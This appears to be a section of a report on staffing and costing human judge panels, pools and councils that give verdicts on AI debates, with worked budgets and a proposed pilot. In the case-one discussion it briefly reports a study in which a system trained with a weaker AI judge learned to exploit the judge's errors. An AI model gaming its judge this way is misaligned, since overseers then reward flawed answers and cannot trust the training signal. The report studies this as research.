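Defences against influence take time and money, as do training, recruitment and checks for drift. How much of this a developer can do depends on how many debates it runs and how long each one takes. The workloads in this section are invented and most of the comparisons are calculations, but the pay rates and other costs come from real citizen bodies and debate experiments.

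### The order of decisions

The developer should first write down what the verdicts are for. If they feed a training signal, only the average matters, so an occasional odd verdict does little harm. If each verdict settles a rule, someone has to be able to explain it to users a year later. A developer that wants both should run two programmes, so that judges who hurried through a batch of debates for a training run don't later find that one of their verdicts has become policy.

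The next step is to estimate the total hours by multiplying the number of debates by the number of judges per debate and the length of a debate, then adding training time. The length is the least certain figure. Judges in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues took 11 minutes, but a debate about values with written reasons could easily take an hour.

Some recent research suggests that debates could be shorter. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that a judge may need to inspect only a tiny part of a debate, which grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. That theorem concerns questions with a right answer, whereas someone weighing the climber's freedom against the family's loss has to consider both cases in full. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that AI judges checking code and logic puzzles did just as well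 without the rebuttals, because a single critique provided most of the benefit. But some New York judges corrected their mistakes only in a later round, so a developer should test shorter value debates before relying on them.

The developer can then rule out any design that takes too much of each person's time. Existing panels give an idea of what people will accept. Toronto's Planning Review Panel was a standing body of 28 residents, drawn by lot to serve for two years. Participedia, a crowd-sourced catalogue whose entry on the panel lacks citations, reports that members spent 40 hours over four Saturdays on orientation. According to DemocracyNext's *MASS LBP Invitation letter and FAQ sheet example*, they were then to meet six times a year. Ostbelgien's designers assumed members would give ten days a year. The City of Toronto's *Toronto’s TransformTO Reference Panel on Climate Action* (2019)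 reports that the 30 members of a one-off panel on climate policy gave 660 hours in total, or 22 hours each. Twelve hours a month would be about twice the Ostbelgien load, though people may accept more if they can work from home for pay.

The developer should decide who gives the verdicts and who oversees them only after this. It should also set the checks, and the conditions for replacing the judges, before the first debate. If it writes those conditions later, it will already know whose verdicts they would remove.

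### Four designs

The developer can also adapt Ostbelgien's division of work instead of using one-off panels, a judge pool or a rotating council that judges. A standing council would choose the questions, approve the briefings and keep the record of rules, and temporary panels would give every verdict. Similarly, members of Toronto's planning panel advised on citywide guidelines but did not review individual development applications.

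| Design | Load on each judge | Leanings over many verdicts | Memory of earlier rules | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off panels | Light, but everyone needs training | Largely cancel | Written record only | Judges depend on the staff |
| Judge pool | Moderate; one round of training per term | Cancel almost as well | Individuals remember, but no group does | Staff may rig the draw |
| Rotating council that judges | Heavy; one round of training per term | Persist for years | Strong | Outsiders can court known members |
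| Procedural council with panels | Light for panels, moderate for the council | Largely cancel | The council keeps it, without a vote | The council may steer the panels |

### What judges cost

Involve, a British charity that runs citizens' assemblies, puts participant costs for about 50 people meeting for 32 hours at £20,000 to £30,000 in its *Frequently asked questions*, or £12.50 to £18.75 per person-hour. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports average pay of £16.93 an hour for judging a debate and £17.50 when people also discussed it in groups. The researchers raised pay during the study, partly to get people to turn up on time for the group sessions. So £17 an hour is a reasonable working figure, although these participants had signed up to an online research platform, and people drawn by lot may want more.

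Paying members often costs less than recruiting them and running their discussions. Ireland's assembly on gender equality spent €229,021 on recruitment, facilitation and note-taking, compared with €92,955 on members' travel and other expenses, according to the Citizens' Assembly's *Procurement and Costs*. Neither figure includes staff salaries. Involve's *Inclusive* sets a maximum of seven members per facilitator, so a group of 24 that discusses its verdicts needs four facilitators. If judges vote alone at home, the developer avoids most of these costs. Discussion did not make judges in the 2026 debate study more accurate, but it raised their average confidence from 66 to 71 out of 100.

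Recruitment costs depend on how many new people a design needs. Toronto sent over 12,000 letters and received just over 500 applications for its 28 places, a response rate of about 4 per cent. Selecting judges by their opinions would cost far more. Rahman and colleagues screened 650 people to find 68 with the mix of beliefs they wanted.

Permanent assemblies could plausibly save money, but this is unproven. *How to use citizens' assemblies permanently*, by the German campaign group Mehr Demokratie, argues that they are cheaper because organisers don't start from scratch each time, but it gives no figures. Echo Live's *Citizens' assemblies cost taxpayers over €6.8 million, new figures reveal* reports that Ireland's first assembly cost over €2 million for five topics and its second over €1.5 million for gender equality alone. The first seems to have cost less per topic, but the topics differed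 so much in size that this comparison means little, and the first assembly was itself temporary.

### Case one: 2,000 debates a month for a training signal

If a developer wants 12 judges on each of 2,000 debates a month, at half an hour per debate, the judging takes 12,000 hours a month. Each member of a 24-person council would have to work 500 hours a month, about three times a full-time job. In a pool of 1,000, each person would work 12 hours.

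One-off panels could spread the hours over more people, but if each person judged ten debates, the organisers would need 2,400 new people every month. Training each of them for 16 hours would take 38,400 hours a month, more than three times as long as the judging. At Toronto's response rate, the organisers would have to send about 690,000 letters a year. A pool that serves for a year needs at least 24,000 letters, and more if the organisers want enough volunteers to fill quotas.

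The judge pool is therefore the right design here. A small council could still choose the pool's questions. Replacing a quarter of the pool every three months would spread the training over the year and ensure there are always newcomers to compare with experienced judges.

At £17 an hour, the judging alone costs £204,000 a month. The developer could cut this to £51,000 by using three judges per debate instead of twelve. The chance error on a single debate would rise from 14 to 29 percentage points, but the monthly average would still reflect the views of the same 1,000 people. Twelve judges are worth paying for only if the developer wants to know how divided people are on each debate.

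It could also have people judge 200 debates a month and train a model to predict their verdicts on the rest. The human work would fall to 1,200 hours a month, still 50 hours for each member of a 24-person council. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) gives some reason for optimism about AI judges. When researchers trained a system on mathematics with a weaker AI model as judge, the system quickly learned to exploit the judge's errors, but the judge stayed reliable throughout training when a critic argued against the system's answers.

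Other results are mixed. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, AI judges given the profiles and beliefs of particular people were right 78.5 per cent of the time after a debate, better than the human judges. In the 2026 debate study, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 per cent, though that drop could be due to chance. All of these researchers could check the answers. On the climbing question, a predicted verdict can be checked only against what people decide when they read the debate themselves, so some of the pool's debates each month should be ones the model has already judged.

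The pool's main weakness is that many members will start to skim, because each judges 24 debates a month, or 288 a year. If members' scores on hidden test questions fall the longer they serve, while newcomers' scores hold steady, the organisers should double the pool to 2,000. This would halve each member's load and require only extra recruitment and training.

### Case two: 120 rules a year

Here the judges settle ten rules a month, with 24 judges on each debate. Each judge needs 16 hours of training, then an hour per debate to read, discuss and write down their reasons. Including training, a member of a one-off panel spends 26 hours on ten verdicts, or 2.6 hours each. A council member who serves a full term spends 196 hours on 180 verdicts, or about 1.1 hours each.

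| Arrangement | New judges a year | Hours per judge per verdict | Total hours a year | Pay at £17 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly panels, 16 hours' training | 288 | 2.6 | 7,488 | £127,000 |
| Monthly panels, six-hour course | 288 | 1.6 | 4,608 | £78,000 |
| Quarterly panels, 16 hours' training | 96 | 1.5 | 4,416 | £75,000 |
| Rotating council | 16 | 1.1 | 3,136 | £53,000 |

The council is the cheapest design, and ten hours a month is a heavy but possible load for its members. Most of its cost advantage over monthly panels comes from the assumption that judges need 16 hours of training. With the six-hour course described earlier, monthly panels cost £25,000 a year more in pay than the council, plus the cost of recruiting 272 more people.

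Monthly panels with a procedural council above them look like the best choice. A council of 24 members meeting for six seven-hour days a year adds about £17,000, bringing total pay to £95,000. That is £42,000 more than for a council that judges the debates itself. In return, the leanings of a few dozen people don't affect all 120 rules, which will govern what the assistant tells every user. If newly trained panels miss many more unanswered arguments than practised judges do, the developer can switch to quarterly panels and give them the longer training.

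Panels will sometimes contradict each other, for example when one panel's rule on free diving conflicts with another's on climbing. The procedural council should then put both questions to three new panels and pool their 72 votes, rather than settle the matter itself.

This design is weakest where the council words the questions and turns verdicts into rules. A council that favours caution could write "only if the risk is low" into a rule that the panel meant to apply to all competent adults. To catch this, the organisers can ask everyone on the panel whether the final text states what they decided. If a quarter of those who voted for a rule say it doesn't, and this happens with several rules, the council is steering the outcome. Council members could also review their own work, as Toronto's planning panel did after its first year, but that can't replace asking the panel.

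### Case three: a few linked disputes

Suppose the developer has only six disputes a year, all about how far an assistant should help adults with legal but dangerous activities. After the one about the climb, the developer faces others about free diving, extreme fasting and so on. Users will compare the answers, and a rule that respects the diver's freedom but not the climber's will look arbitrary.

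A rotating council that judges is a good fit. The load is light enough for a council of 75, which is much less likely than one of 24 to have the wrong majority on a close question. If the organisers replace 25 members every six months and each dispute takes a day, a member hears nine disputes in an 18-month term. Members serve long enough to remember why the council decided the climbing case as it did, but not enough to become professionals. At Involve's minimum of £75 a day, members' pay comes to about £41,000 a year, including two days' training for each newcomer. Eleven facilitators at every meeting will probably cost more.

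NICE replaced its standing council with new groups for each topic, which counts against this recommendation. According to NICE, 56 people attended five workshops in 2023 on how it should choose its priorities, and 23 people attended four in 2025 on whether treatments for severe disease should get extra weight. However, these topics are only loosely linked, and NICE's board can reconcile the answers because the participants only advise it. A developer that has promised to adopt the verdicts has no board to reconcile them. If the developer knows all six disputes in advance, though, it doesn't need a standing council, because one large panel could hear them over a few weekends and then disband.

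NICE also feeds the findings of its 2025 workshops into a survey of a large, representative sample. The developer could borrow this idea to address the council's main weakness, which is that a single leaning can affect every linked rule. Once a year, 75 new people drawn by lot should judge one of the disputes without seeing the council's verdict. The council is failing if the two groups differ by more than about 16 percentage points, or if smaller gaps are in the same direction year after year.

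### When to replace the judges

A judge should lose her place for hiding a conflict of interest, selling her vote or being repeatedly absent without a reason, but never for how she votes or scores on a test. Someone independent of the developer should decide on removals and publish how many judges were removed and why. Otherwise the developer could use the rules to get rid of people whose verdicts it dislikes, as Bentham accused the Crown of doing.

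Deciding when to replace a whole council is harder. A drift of ten points is large enough to worry about, but the estimate described earlier had a standard error of about seven points, so a council that hadn't drifted at all would appear to have moved ten points or more about 15 per cent of the time. The organisers should therefore follow a ten-point reading with a second test, the one that uses a newly informed panel. If that panel doesn't move the same way, they should end every member's term on the same day, so that newcomers don't inherit the old habits.

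Proof that an outside group has won over several members should lead to the same result without a second test. If the only finding is that veterans judge no better than newcomers, nobody has done anything wrong, and the organisers can shorten the terms of future intakes.

If old verdicts were used as a training signal, a developer can drop the suspect ones and train again. Rules have to stay in force until someone replaces them, so fresh panels should rehear the debates behind doubtful rules, starting with those that passed by one or two votes.

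### A pilot

A developer could test much of this before committing to a design. In a two-year pilot, a rotating council and fresh panels would judge the same ten debates each month from stored transcripts. The council would need most of the first year to build up its normal mix of new and experienced members, so the main comparison would come from the second year. By the end of the pilot, the first members to join for a full 18-month term would have completed it.

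One council would not be enough, because its members influence each other. The 2026 debate study had the same problem within its small discussion groups, so it treated each group as a single unit in its statistical tests. Three councils with no common tendency would still all move in the same direction 25 per cent of the time. With six councils, that falls to about 3 per cent. Paying six councils of 12 costs no more than paying three of 24, so the pilot should use the smaller councils and keep them separate from one another. It would also recruit two new panels of 12 each month.

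Everyone should agree in advance to serve either a month or up to 18 months, and a lottery should then decide which. Otherwise, the council members would be people with more time to spare, and the organisers couldn't tell the effect of long service from the effect of who volunteered. To measure willingness separately, the organisers could send 2,000 letters offering a month's service and 2,000 offering 18 months, which is enough to distinguish an acceptance rate of 4 per cent from one of 2.5 per cent.

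If everyone took the six-hour course, the pilot would require about 27,400 hours, or £465,000 in pay. Halving the number of debates would save a good deal of money, but then nobody would judge 180 debates, and the pilot is meant to test the effect of that much experience.

Each month, one debate should have a known answer. In the second year, council members would give 864 private verdicts on these debates and panels would give 288, so a difference in accuracy of less than about six points could be due to chance. Members would also take the matched-debate tests for drift, and the new panels would be used to track changes in the public. Some briefings should leave out an important fact, such as what happens to climbers whom the assistant turns away, so that the organisers can count the people who ask about it.

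There would be a good case for using a council as judge if members were at least six points more accurate than the panels and the six councils stayed close to where they started. If the accuracy gap is near zero, the organisers can rule out an advantage of that size and should choose fresh panels, especially if all six councils have shifted in the same direction. If members become more accurate but the councils drift apart from each other, a judge pool would be a better choice, because people in it gain experience without belonging to a fixed group. If council members are no better at judging but much better at noticing missing facts, the developer should have them check the briefings and leave the verdicts to panels.

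The pilot can't show much about capture, since nobody has a reason to try to influence judges whose verdicts change nothing. A developer that later adopts a council should therefore have fresh panels judge some of the same debates once the verdicts count. If the council's verdicts start to differ from the panels' only on gambling, for example, the auditor should first look at council members' contacts with gambling companies.
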